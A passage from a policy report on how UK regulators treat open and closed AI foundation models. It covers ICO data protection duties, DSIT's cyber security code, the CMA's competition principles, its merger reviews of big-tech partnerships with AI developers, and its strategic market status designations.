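The firm and its customers will probably be joint controllers for at least some uses, so they have to agree who does what, including who answers residents' requests. The firm also has to give customers useful information about the training data and the model's limits. It can restrict how many questions a customer asks, keep logs and suspend anyone who seems to be trying to extract personal details. But customers will also type personal data into the model, which the firm will have to protect too.

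#### If it publishes the weights

A firm that wants to publish a model's weights first has to decide whether they contain personal data. If they do, it has to remove the data or have a lawful basis for publishing it, and consider what people could do with the model afterwards.

A firm that releases an open model also has to choose a licence. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses, has no data protection terms, so the firm could not count it as a safeguard. The firm could write its own licence forbidding people to extract personal details, but it would have to show that users obeyed, and it probably could not afford to sue those who did not. That restriction would also stop the licence from being open-source in the strict sense. The firm could ask people to register before they download the model, though this would not stop them from passing on copies. An advantage of open release is that the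 firm never handles the questions people put to the model, and businesses that adapt the model are responsible for their own use of personal data.

#### When someone asks for erasure

A year later, a resident finds that the model gives out her home address and asks the firm to erase it. The firm normally has a month to respond. The right to erasure is not absolute, and the firm could refuse if it had an overriding legitimate interest in keeping the data, but that would be hard to argue for a private person's address. If the firm cannot identify her data, it has to tell her so and let her supply more details. Suppose it finds the address and has to comply. In either case, it deletes the address from its training files and then has to deal with the model.

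If the firm sells access to the model, it can add a filter that day to stop the model from giving out the address. The ICO warns that a filter may not be enough, because the address is still in the model. The firm may therefore have to retrain the model without the address, which could be very expensive, or make the model "unlearn" it, which the ICO considered impractical for large models in 2024. But once the firm has a corrected model, it can replace the old one for every customer at once.

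If the firm has published the weights, it can withdraw the old files and release a corrected version, but it cannot delete other people's copies. By law, a controller that has made personal data public must take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the erasure request, considering the available technology and the cost. The firm could put a notice on the download page and write to registered users and to companies that host the model. Any business still using the old version would then have to consider the resident's request itself, but she might never learn which businesses those were.

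So the open firm might comply with the law, perhaps at less cost than the closed one, even though anyone with an old copy of the model could still get the resident's address. This is why the ICO puts so much weight on what an open developer does before release. If the firm had removed private addresses before training, the resident would have had nothing to complain about under either method.

### What the cyber security code expects

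Ministers gave open-source developers more leeway on cyber security. DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 principles for protecting AI systems from attack. The code is voluntary and covers both proprietary and open-source models, but the department noted that some provisions for developers are "less applicable" to systems that involve open-source models. The code does not cover academics who build systems only for research.

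Several provisions depend on what a developer controls. A developer that offers an interface must protect it, for example by limiting how quickly customers can send requests, so this requirement doesn't affect developers that only publish weights. Developers must provide security patches "where possible". If they make parts of a model available to others, they must publish cryptographic hashes, short codes that let recipients check that nobody has tampered with a file.

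The government consulted on a draft code in 2024 and received 123 responses. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) describes two changes related to open source. Respondents said that a provision on informing users about a model's functions would be hard to implement for open-source models, and officials narrowed it to security updates. They also widened the definition of a developer to include people who adapt an existing model. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model therefore has a developer's responsibilities under the code, as the original publisher does.

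Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about cost, 62 per cent expected the code to have financial or other effects on them. Very few gave figures, so their answers do not show whether open-source developers would pay more than others.

The practical guidance goes further in adjusting expectations. DSIT commissioned it from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos. His *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* compares a company that sells access to a language model with a small organisation that publishes one for legal work and earns money from support contracts. To detect unusual behaviour, the company sets up automatic alerts for sudden increases in sensitive requests, while the small organisation encourages users to report problems by e-mail. The company e-mails its customers about security patches, and the small organisation posts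 them on community forums. If users cannot update an old version, Sotiropoulos suggests that the organisation advise them to run it in isolation from their other systems.

Open developers could worry much less if the ICO accepted similar substitutes. But the code is voluntary and mainly concerns attacks on AI systems, whereas data protection law gives individuals enforceable rights, and the ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An e-mail address for reporting faults may be sensible security practice for a small organisation, but it would be weak evidence that a licence was protecting people's data.

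### Is the same duty harder for open developers?

There is a good case that the ICO's approach favours closed models. One respondent to its first consultation thought it inappropriate to make developers impose controls on later users, and predicted a "fundamental chilling effect" on open-source AI in Britain. The ICO made no major change to its position in response to comments about costs and benefits. In its December response, it also did not explain what evidence would show that a licence was effective. A large company can pay lawyers to prepare a defence, but a small one may decide to sell access instead of releasing its model openly, because it can show a regulator its logs and controls more easily than it can show that thousands of users are obeying a licence.

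OpenUK (2024), which represents open technology businesses, argued that the ICO had also overlooked the benefits of open models and the risks of closed ones. It said that openness builds trust and control because people can examine a model, while closed components carry risks that outsiders cannot see. Almond and Hayter partly answered this the following year by recognising the value of outside scrutiny, but they did not say that such scrutiny would count in an open developer's favour when the ICO assessed its handling of personal data.

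The best defence of the regulators is that someone whose address appears in a model is no safer because its developer chose a form of release that it cannot reverse. If the ICO excused developers from controlling misuse because they no longer could, it would reward them for giving up control. Closed developers also have burdens, including sharing responsibility for how customers use their models and protecting everything that people type into their products. Keeping the weights private does not guarantee compliance either. In *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI*, Privacy International's overall assessment was that the major generative AI models cannot uphold people's data protection rights.

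Each argument is right about some models, depending on how much personal data remains in the weights. A small developer that trains a specialist model on carefully cleaned text may have less to do if it publishes the weights than if it runs a service, because it has no customer conversations to protect. The duty is harder to meet for an open developer whose model was trained on large amounts of web text, as many general-purpose models are, because it is harder to be sure that no personal data remains. For these models, data protection law probably favours closed release in practice, though neither regulator set out to favour it.

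It is hard to say how large this effect is, because only eight organisations answered the ICO's question about the impact of its views on controllers. One expected a major impact, two a moderate one, and five little or none. The ICO suggested that the low response could reflect limited concern, but small developers may have lacked the time or legal knowledge to reply. Better evidence would come from asking developers that decided against publishing weights in Britain for their reasons.

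## How does the competition regulator judge whether the market is diverse enough?

The CMA wants both open and closed models to stay on the market, but it has no numerical test of whether there are enough of them. Its 2023 and 2024 reports on foundation models set no minimum number of developers and no maximum share for any one of them. The reports describe healthy and unhealthy markets, list the developments that could lead to either, and set out principles for judging how firms behave. This approach suits a young market, where any fixed threshold could soon be out of date, but companies can't tell how much diversity the market would have to lose before the CMA acted.

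### The open questions of 2023

For its first report, in September 2023, the CMA consulted more than 70 developers, business users, consumer groups, academics and others. In the good outcome it described, several independent firms compete to make the leading models, newcomers can get the chips and data they need, and customers can choose between open and closed models. In the bad outcome, only a handful of firms can get those inputs, and those firms can keep their models closed and impose unfair prices and terms. The CMA identified six uncertainties that could push the market toward either outcome, including whether developers would keep publishing competitive open models.

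Much depended on the cost of building a leading model. Developers had trained mainly on public web pages, and the best of that text might soon run out. If further progress required data that only a few companies owned, newcomers would struggle, especially if courts restricted training on copyrighted work. Models might also keep growing, and larger models need more chips to train. The CMA put Google's 2018 model BERT at 354 million parameters, while some later models had hundreds of billions. But developers were also learning to get similar performance from smaller models.

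The regulator also considered what customers need. A shop that wants to sort its customer reviews does not need the best model, so suppliers of smaller or older models can compete for its business. If most customers insisted on the best model, a few firms might end up supplying nearly everyone. The same could happen if one general model became so good at every task that nobody needed specialised ones.

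The CMA also asked whether large technology companies had an advantage that rivals could not overcome. These companies can spread the cost of training over many products and learn from the feedback of millions of users. But later entrants can copy what worked, avoid their predecessors' legal mistakes and build on published model weights.

The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright objected in *The UK CMA's AI Foundation Models Initial Report* (2023) that the CMA had given no evidence that any of these uncertainties was likely to materialise. The CMA had conceded much of this in a footnote, where it called the outcomes "stylised" and did not claim that any of them would happen. A regulator can reasonably watch for a danger before it knows how likely the danger is, but it needs better evidence than the CMA's 2023 report provided before it restricts what a company can do.

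### The six principles

The CMA's *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, a press release from the same day, listed seven principles. In April 2024 the CMA merged "flexibility", the ability to switch between models or use several, into "choice". For each of the remaining six, the CMA also described what would concern it.

| Principle | What the CMA wants | What would concern it |
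|---|---|---|
| Access | Developers can get data, compute, expertise and funding without undue restriction, and newcomers can keep challenging early leaders | A firm restricts an input it controls to shield itself from competition, or uses a partnership or its own presence at several levels of the supply chain to weaken rivals |
| Diversity | The market sustains a range of business models and of models, open and closed, general and specialised | The range shrinks over time, or firms with new approaches cannot compete effectively with established ones |
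| Choice | Customers can decide how to use models, switch between them, use several at once and take their data with them | A powerful firm exploits its position in another market to distort customers' choice of model |
| Fair dealing | The best products win | A firm unfairly favours its own products, or makes customers take one product to get another |
| Transparency | Businesses and consumers know a model's risks and limits | Developers or deployers fail to pass on the information that others need |
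| Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for what a model produces | A firm does not take responsibility for the part it controls, or does too little to protect consumers |

Diversity concerns which models exist, which is different from whether a customer can choose between them. A business whose contract or software ties it to one model has no choice, even if the market has twenty good ones.

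The principles are not law, so a company can fall short of one without breaking the law. To act, the CMA would have to use its powers over mergers, anti-competitive conduct, consumer protection or the most powerful digital firms. This is a particular problem for diversity, because the market can become less diverse without anyone behaving badly. Mistral broke no rule when it moved its newer models to paid licences, and it may have needed the money. If ten other developers did the same for equally good reasons, the CMA would have cause for concern but no company to take action against.

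Open Loop, a policy research programme created by Meta, tested whether companies could use the principles. Taja Naidoo, Maartje Nugteren and Ali Shah published the results in February 2025 as *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles*. In September and October 2024, the programme worked with the consultancy Accenture to survey 14 organisations in Britain, including start-ups, large companies and public bodies. It also interviewed their staff and held workshops with outside experts. Meta has an interest in the results because it publishes model weights and is one of the five large firms whose growing role worries the CMA.

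All the respondents thought it important to have a range of models. But five of the 14 organisations knew little or nothing about the principles when the study began, and none knew them very well. Only two thought they could act on the access principle. That low number may partly reflect whom Open Loop asked, because most participants used or adapted other firms' models and had few chips and little training data to withhold. A more serious complaint was that participants did not know how much access or transparency would be enough. The CMA had chosen not to set thresholds, so they could not check their own conduct.

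### The three risks of 2024

By April 2024 the CMA was more worried. Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review Into AI Foundation Models* (2024) quotes Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, as saying that "we were curious" when the work began but "we have real concerns" now. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Update paper* (2024) sets out three risks, all involving a few technology companies that already had power in other markets.

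One of the CMA's concerns was that firms controlling key inputs would restrict access to them. A cloud company that also sells its own model has a reason to keep chips from a rival developer. If it also runs a search engine or sells office software, it may have a second reason, because a good model could help a newcomer build a replacement for those products. The CMA also worried about expertise, citing press reports that OpenAI had offered annual pay packages worth up to $10 million to attract researchers from Google.

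Another risk was that powerful firms would use the products people already have to steer them towards particular models. Microsoft was building its Copilot assistant into Office, Windows and the Bing search engine, and Google was adding its own model to search. The CMA accepted that this could make the products better. But most people are likely to try the built-in assistant first, and a rival may be unable to build its own into the same products. The advantage can also grow, because a popular product generates data that its owner can use to improve the model.

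The third risk was that partnerships would extend the power of large firms over developers that looked independent. The CMA did not regard partnerships as bad in themselves, and thought that some might be essential for a small developer's success. It would be more concerned if one partner:

- controlled an input that developers needed;
- had power in a market where customers would use the model;
- gained influence over how the other developed or sold its models.

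The CMA would also worry more if the model was highly capable. It noted that some partnerships fell outside the merger rules, and that firms might have designed them to.

These risks would be greater in a market that tends towards a single winner. If each new user makes a service better for everyone else, or if more data keeps improving it, the leader can pull so far ahead that even a better product cannot catch up. The CMA thought some markets where firms were using foundation models already had these features.

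Most of the evidence for the three risks was about market structure, such as which firms owned key inputs and which had invested in one another. It showed that large firms could restrict competition and might gain from doing so. The CMA had much less evidence that they had actually restricted it, and it acknowledged that developers were competing intensely for investment and talent.

Publishing weights only partly reduces these risks. A start-up with a free model still depends on other companies for chips and has to persuade people to switch from the assistant built into their word processor.

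### How an open model can hold down a closed model's price

The CMA says open models make it cheaper to enter the market. It cited consultants' estimates from March 2023 that creating a new leading model cost $50 million to $90 million or more, while adapting an existing one with a company's own data cost from $1 million to more than $10 million. A company that starts from published weights avoids the cost of creating a new model.

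Open models also give customers an alternative. Suppose an accountancy firm uses a closed model, but could spend £20,000 once to move to an open model that does the job equally well and costs £60,000 a year to run. If the closed model costs more than £80,000 a year, the firm would save money by switching, even in the first year. The possibility of losing the customer can hold down the price of the closed model even if the firm never switches. The open model only has to be good enough for the firm's work, not the best available.

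The threat weakens if nobody updates the open model. If a new closed model saves the firm an extra £50,000 of staff time each year, its developer can charge up to £130,000 before the firm would gain by leaving in the first year, even though the open weights are still available. Customers therefore depend on the open model's sponsor, the organisation that pays for its training, to keep releasing better versions.

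The CMA found that sponsors of open models could stop releasing them or restrict their use. A prominent publisher of open models said it intended to stop developing them. Meta had licensed its first LLaMA model for research only. It allowed commercial use of Llama 2, but not by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and it limited the use of the model's output to improve other language models. The CMA also repeated a warning from the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, about firms that are "open first, closed later". Such a firm publishes its models until enough developers and customers depend on it, and then stops.

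Regulation could also discourage sponsors. The CMA said in 2024 that rules should not place a disproportionate burden on open models, and that rules only large firms could afford to follow would keep smaller ones out. It supported a House of Lords committee's call to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy. But in 2023 it had recognised that open models could help criminals write more convincing scams, so measures that promote competition may conflict with safety.

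At first there was little reliable evidence that open models were good enough to play this part. The CMA cited Vicuna, a small open model whose developers claimed it had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. They had used another model, GPT-4, to grade the answers, and the CMA noted doubts about how developers choose such measures. It also cited a leaked memo in which a Google engineer argued that open models threatened the company, but this was only one employee's view.

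Participants in Open Loop's study rated open models higher than closed ones for ease of development, at 4.1 against 3.6 out of 5, and thought closed models were more likely to make customers dependent on a supplier. Open models scored 4.3 for security and privacy and closed models 4.2, a gap that could have resulted from one or two of the 14 respondents changing their answers by one point. Participants found open models harder to staff and integrate. Only one organisation had experience of fully open models, though the survey counted downloadable models separately. The study therefore supports the idea that businesses see open models as a real alternative, but it provides little evidence on whether they would switch to one if prices rose.

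### How many suppliers is an open model?

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage market share and add up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equally sized firms score 100. The example below is only an illustration, as the CMA has not used this method to judge the diversity of foundation models.

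If four models account for 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of use in Britain, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. Now suppose the model with 20 per cent is open, and ten hosts each supply a tenth of its use. If each host counts as a separate supplier with 2 per cent, the 400 in the sum becomes ten times 4, or 40, and the index falls to 2,640 even though the market is the same.

The table also shows two other ways to count the same market. The last column shows 10,000 divided by the index, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index.

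| What the index counts | Shares (per cent) | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| Sellers, if ten independent hosts share the open model | 40, 30, 10 and ten of 2 | 2,640 | 3.8 |
| Sellers, if the largest closed developer hosts half of the open model's use | 50, 30, 10 and five of 2 | 3,520 | 2.8 |
| Revenue by model, if half of the open model's use is on customers' own machines | 44.4, 33.3, 11.1, 11.1 | 3,333 | 3.0 |

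The number of developers is the better measure of independence, because all ten hosts depend on the same developer. If that developer puts a restrictive licence on the next version of its model, all ten are affected at once. The number of hosts is useful for the narrower question of whether customers can get a good price and reliable service for that one model. If one host raises its price or goes offline, customers can try the other nine.

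Counting hosts can also make the market look more concentrated. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own models and sell access to other firms' models. In the third row of the table, the largest closed developer also hosts half of the open model's use, and the index rises to 3,520. A customer who switches from that developer's model to the open one might still be paying the same company.

The final row shows a problem with using revenue to measure market shares. A business that runs downloaded weights on its own computers pays nobody for access, so sales figures don't include its use. This makes the market look more concentrated than it is, and the businesses left out may be the hardest for any supplier to exploit.

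None of these figures reflects that copies of an open model keep working after its developer leaves the market. To measure diversity, a regulator could count the developers, then check who owns and finances them, and separately report how many hosts each open model has.

### How the fears compare with the market of 2026

More companies can now make a leading model than in the bad outcome the CMA described. In early 2024, many people considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the best model. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had frontier models, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek were publishing the weights of very capable ones.

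Some smaller companies did less well. In 2023 the CMA cited Adept as a start-up that had raised money to develop its own models. A few months later Adept claimed that its newest model was the third most capable of its kind, but in June 2024 its founders left for Amazon. Microsoft had already hired the chief executive and other staff of Inflection, another developer. These cases support the CMA's fear that small developers would struggle to stay independent of large technology companies, even though the number of strong competitors grew.

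Developers also kept releasing open models, but many of these came from China, which the CMA had not emphasised. The three open releases that it singled out in its 2024 CMA update were from French, American and Canadian companies. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and coding, and other Chinese developers followed with strong open models. OpenAI, which was preparing an open model according to press reports in 2023, released two in August 2025.

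The Chinese releases fit the CMA's theory quite well. Cursor reportedly used one of Moonshot's open models to undercut a closed competitor, which is what cheaper entry should make possible. But Moonshot and Alibaba have since put revenue conditions on their flagship models, so the fear that sponsors would change their terms was also justified.

The CMA would need to redraw its map of partnerships to judge how independent these developers are, because the six large firms on it are all American. Alibaba, which sells cloud computing and makes its own models, disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36 per cent of Moonshot. Counting the two as entirely separate suppliers would overstate the market's diversity.

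Prices have mostly fallen. OpenAI charged 30 dollars per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to GPT-4 when it launched the model in March 2023, and 1.25 dollars for GPT-5 when it launched in August 2025. The cost of a finished task fell by less, because newer models often produce many more tokens to reach an answer. Competition probably explains some of the fall, but so do better chips and more efficient models. Some prices have also risen, including DeepSeek's price for V4-Pro.

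Switching between providers remains the hardest part to judge. Most of the organisations that spoke to the CMA for its 2024 report had not changed provider. One thought the cost was bearable and comparable to that of changing other software or hardware. Others worried about exclusive contracts and technical obstacles, and said that protection against copyright claims affected which model they chose. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had promised to cover customers who faced such claims, but smaller developers might not be able to afford to do the same.

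Since then, services such as OpenRouter have made it easy to send a simple request to a different model or host. They are little help to a business that has spent months connecting a model to its documents and software and checking that the results are reliable.

DeepSeek's price rise is a good test of competition, because any host could still offer V4-Pro from the free weights. If many customers moved to other hosts or models, the open licence was limiting what DeepSeek could charge. If they stayed, switching may have been too difficult, or the other hosts may have been no cheaper. The CMA says it may publish further updates on AI markets "from time to time", and figures on how British customers responded to a price rise like this one would be much better evidence of competition than another count of models.

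## What can the regulator do when a few firms control chips, cloud and distribution?

The CMA has two main tools. Merger control lets it examine a deal and block it if it would substantially reduce competition. The strategic market status (SMS) regime, which Parliament created in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, lets it write rules for a powerful digital firm even when there is no merger. In 2024 and 2025 the CMA reviewed five partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers under the merger rules. It found that it had jurisdiction over only one, which it cleared. It has gone further with the SMS regime, but so far it has designated firms only in search and mobile phones, with business software likely to follow. It has not designated any company for supplying foundation models.

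### When a partnership counts as a merger

The CMA can review a deal only if it creates what the Enterprise Act 2002 calls a "relevant merger situation". For a completed deal, three conditions must hold:

- **Control:** two businesses have ceased to be distinct, usually because one has gained enough control over the other.
- **Size:** the target's British turnover, or the firms' share of a British market, is large enough.
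- **Timing:** the CMA refers the deal for an in-depth investigation within four months of its completion, or of the main facts coming out if that happens later.

Only after establishing these does the CMA ask whether the deal harms competition.

Control has three levels. The lowest is material influence, the ability to sway how a company behaves in the market. The next is de facto control, the ability to decide that behaviour without holding a majority of votes. The highest is a controlling interest. A move to a higher level counts as a new merger.

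A firm can gain material influence over another with few or no shares in it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) explains how a cloud contract could give a supplier this influence. If the contract tied a developer to one supplier of compute, or restricted how the developer could sell its models, the supplier might be able to steer the developer's business.

In 2024 a deal met the size condition if the target had British turnover above £70 million, or if the two firms overlapped and together supplied at least 25 per cent of a product or service in Britain. The 2024 Act raised the turnover figure to £100 million from January 2025. It also added a test that *Refining the UK competition regime*, a guide by the law firm Macfarlanes, calls "hybrid". Under this test, one firm must have at least a 33 per cent share of supply and British turnover above £350 million,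 while the other needs only a link to the United Kingdom, and the two do not have to be competitors.

### The five partnerships

| Deal and decision | What the large firm obtained | Control | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral, May 2024 | Bonds convertible into less than 1% of Mistral; commitments to use and sell through Microsoft's cloud | No material influence | Not decided | No jurisdiction |
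| Microsoft and Inflection, September 2024 | Almost all of Inflection's staff and a non-exclusive licence to its technology | Yes, over part of Inflection's business | Yes, on share of supply | Jurisdiction, then clearance |
| Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | A $4 billion investment convertible into non-voting shares; a role as Anthropic's main cloud provider for certain work | Not decided | No, on either test | No jurisdiction |
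| Alphabet and Anthropic, November 2024 | Non-voting shares, convertible debt, and non-exclusive compute and distribution deals | No material influence | Turnover too low; share not decided | No jurisdiction |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | Investments of over $13 billion, an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and a major role in supplying its compute | Material influence since 2019, but no move up to de facto control | Not decided | No jurisdiction |

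Mistral was the easiest case. Microsoft had invested €15 million and had no board seat. Mistral bought most of its compute elsewhere and also offered its models through Amazon and the data company Snowflake. Microsoft could not veto any of Mistral's commercial decisions, so the CMA found that Mistral did not depend on Microsoft in a way that would give Microsoft material influence.

The Inflection case was more important for the law because Microsoft hired nearly all of the company's staff, including two founders, and licensed its technology instead of buying the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* treats this as a merger because the team could continue its old work inside Microsoft. It adds that hiring a team with the right know-how might be enough to count as a merger even if no other assets were transferred. A large company therefore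 cannot avoid review just by recruiting a developer's staff instead of buying its shares.

The CMA measured Microsoft and Inflection's combined share of British visits to chatbot websites. It included ChatGPT in Microsoft's share because Microsoft already had material influence over OpenAI, and the combined share came to more than 25 per cent. But Inflection's chatbot, Pi, added less than five percentage points. Pi had struggled to keep its users, and rivals could easily copy the features that made it different. The CMA concluded that there was no realistic prospect of the deal substantially reducing competition.

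The two Anthropic cases failed for different reasons. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* records that Amazon could advise on significant business issues and would be told of any potential change of control in time to make a counteroffer. The CMA considered whether these rights and the cloud agreement together amounted to material influence, but it did not have to decide, because Anthropic was too small in Britain. Under the hybrid test, it probably would have to decide today. The CMA has since put Amazon's share of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure at 30 to 40 per cent, and it has wide discretion over which services to measure. If it found a share of at least 33 per cent, it would have to decide whether Amazon had material influence.

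Google had consultation rights too. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) gives them little weight, partly because other investors had similar rights and might want different things. Anthropic also got its compute from more than one supplier, mainly Amazon, and was raising money from several sources. The CMA reviewed internal documents and found frequent contact with Google, but mostly between technical staff carrying out the agreements.

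This reasoning is sound for deciding whether Google alone could steer Anthropic, but it is less reassuring about diversity, one of the CMA's six principles for AI markets. Two companies that build their own models had each invested in a competitor and sold it essential services. Merger law assesses each relationship separately and has no way to add up their effects. Under this approach, a second powerful investor counts as evidence that the first has less influence.

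### How Microsoft's hold over OpenAI escaped review

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), this gave Microsoft material influence over OpenAI, which Microsoft acknowledged during the investigation. The CMA had not opened a case in 2019 because the AI industry was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was selling nothing in Britain. When Microsoft told the CMA about a further $10 billion investment in early 2023, it was too late to review the original deal, and officials thought Microsoft's level of control had probably not changed since 2019.

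The CMA could therefore intervene only if Microsoft had moved up to de facto control. It began to suspect this in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him days later. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. But the board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events without driving them.

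For years, Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of compute, and the CMA found that it could use this position to put significant pressure on OpenAI. In 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with another company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft did not even have material influence over it, but later described ways Microsoft could exert influence over five critical inputs.

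Other evidence suggested that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. OpenAI had made a deal with Apple and raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from a group that included outside investors. In January 2025 Microsoft loosened its exclusive rights, which let OpenAI get computing power for research and training from other suppliers. The CMA relied particularly on these recent changes when it decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but not control. It might have decided differently a year earlier. The investigation may also have encouraged the companies to loosen the arrangement, but the published decision contains no proof of that.

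The case shows a gap in merger control. The CMA can review a partnership when a large firm first gains influence over a developer, which may be years before the developer has a product that raises competition concerns. It can review the partnership again only when the firm comes close to running the developer. Between those two points, Microsoft's investment grew from $1 billion to over $13 billion without giving the CMA anything new to review.

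Some competition lawyers have the opposite complaint. Cleary Gottlieb's *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation* says Britain's rules for taking on merger cases are among the most flexible in the world, and that the material influence and share of supply tests can leave companies uncertain whether the CMA will investigate. Both complaints can be right, because a vague threshold can worry a company making a small investment and still do nothing about an old investment that has become much more powerful.

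The CMA also stressed that it could have concerns about a deal even if it had no jurisdiction to review it as a merger. The Competition Act 1998 prohibits agreements that restrict competition and abuses of a dominant position, and neither prohibition depends on one firm controlling another. The CMA could use the Act against an exclusive cloud contract that kept other developers from getting chips. But it would have to prove the infringement, whereas merger control allows it to stop a deal because of harm it expects.

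### How the SMS regime works

SMS avoids the question of who controls a developer and looks instead at a firm's power in a particular activity. The CMA has nine months to investigate. To designate a firm, it must find that:

1. The firm carries on a digital activity, such as an internet service or the supply of software, that has a link to the United Kingdom.
2. It has substantial and entrenched market power in that activity, judged by looking ahead at least five years.
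3. Its position is strategically significant. The firm may be very large in the activity, many other businesses may depend on it, or it may be able to extend its power into other markets or strongly influence how other firms behave.
4. Its group has turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the United Kingdom.

The turnover condition keeps small developers out of the regime altogether, whether their models are open or closed.

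Designation lasts five years and is not a finding of wrongdoing, as the CMA (2026) said when it opened its Microsoft case. It allows the CMA to impose conduct requirements, which Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business?* describes as bespoke legal obligations. Each must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. A requirement might stop a firm from favouring its own products or make it let rivals' software work with its own. The CMA must consult first and show that the requirement is proportionate. It can fine a firm up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover for a breach, which for Microsoft would be about $24.5 billion, based on revenue of about $245 billion in its 2024 financial year.

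Pro-competition interventions deal with the structure of a market. The CMA must first investigate whether something about the designated activity is harming competition, which can take another nine months. It can then order almost any remedy that it could impose after a full market investigation, including the sale of part of a business. It can also test a remedy before making it permanent, which is useful when customers' reactions are hard to predict.

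The regime partly closes the gap in merger control. A designated firm must tell the CMA before completing certain deals worth at least £25 million. This duty starts when the firm's holding of shares or votes in a company with a British connection reaches 15 per cent. The notice would give the CMA time to look into a growing investment. But the CMA can act against the deal only if the ordinary merger tests are met, and a firm that gains influence through a cloud contract, without acquiring shares, does not have to report it.

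### Google's search and its AI answers

The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025, its first use of the regime. Google handled more than 90 per cent of searches in Britain. The designation included AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results, and AI Mode, which lets people search through a conversation. It left out the Gemini assistant, though the CMA said it would keep this under review. Later that month the CMA designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms.

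The designation covers Google's AI Mode but not its Gemini assistant, although the two use similar technology and people can ask either one to compare boilers. There was a reasonable case for this in 2025, since Google's dominance in search was well established and its position among AI assistants was not. But if people move their questions from search to assistants, the rules could cover a shrinking part of Google's business.

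In January 2026 the CMA consulted on its first conduct requirements for Google's search service. One would let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and similar features while remaining in ordinary search results. At the time, a newspaper that wanted to avoid AI Overviews generally had to accept a poorer search listing or none, which few newspapers could risk. Google would also have to credit publishers properly in AI answers. Other proposals covered fair ranking, screens for choosing a search engine, and users' right to move their search data to another service.

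The publishers' requirement would also let them stop Google from using content collected for search to train AI models that it uses outside search. The CMA can therefore limit what Google's other AI products gain from its search business without designating those products. This matters to rival developers, who cannot offer a newspaper search traffic in exchange for its articles and may have to pay for a licence. Whether developers should need permission to train on published work at all is a question for copyright policy.

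### From the cloud investigation to Microsoft's software

In July 2025, an independent CMA inquiry group concluded that competition in cloud services was "not working well" (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*). Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 per cent of British customers' spending on basic infrastructure, and Google was a distant third. Fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched each year. The group blamed this on technical differences between clouds and fees for moving data out. It also found that Microsoft harmed its rivals by making some of its software more expensive to run on their clouds than on its own.

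These barriers also make open models less useful in practice, because a business's ability to switch hosts depends as much on cloud competition as on the model's licence.

The group recommended that the CMA prioritise SMS investigations into both AWS and Microsoft, but the CMA's board chose a different course in March 2026. According to *Cloud remains central to CMA's approach*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, AWS and Microsoft announced their own steps to make it easier to use several clouds, and the CMA would review progress after six months. SCL's *CMA to take action on business software and cloud services* (2026) adds that the CMA would start an SMS investigation into Microsoft in May, covering business software and including the licensing practices that the cloud inquiry had criticised.

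By the six-month review, AWS and Microsoft had cut their switching fees, but the CMA thought both could do more (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). British pressure may not have been the only cause of the cuts, because the EU's Data Act was due to ban switching charges from January 2027. The remaining barriers affected both switching between clouds and using several together (Reuters, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*, 2026).

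In November the CMA asked cloud developers for evidence on identity and access management and on Kubernetes (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). Identity and access management controls which people and programs may use a system, and Kubernetes is open-source software for running applications across many machines. Both can make it difficult to switch cloud providers even when transferring the data costs nothing.

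#### What designation could mean for Copilot's rivals

The Microsoft investigation most closely matches the CMA's earlier concern that large firms would use their existing products to steer people towards their own AI. The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft* reports that the investigation covers Windows, Office, Teams and the Copilot assistant. On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft as having strategic market status. Ingham's *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (2026) reports that the CMA cited barriers to switching and was examining bundling and the position of Copilot's rivals. The designation would cover five digital activities, and EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) lists AI features among the subjects in the CMA's plan for possible further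 work.

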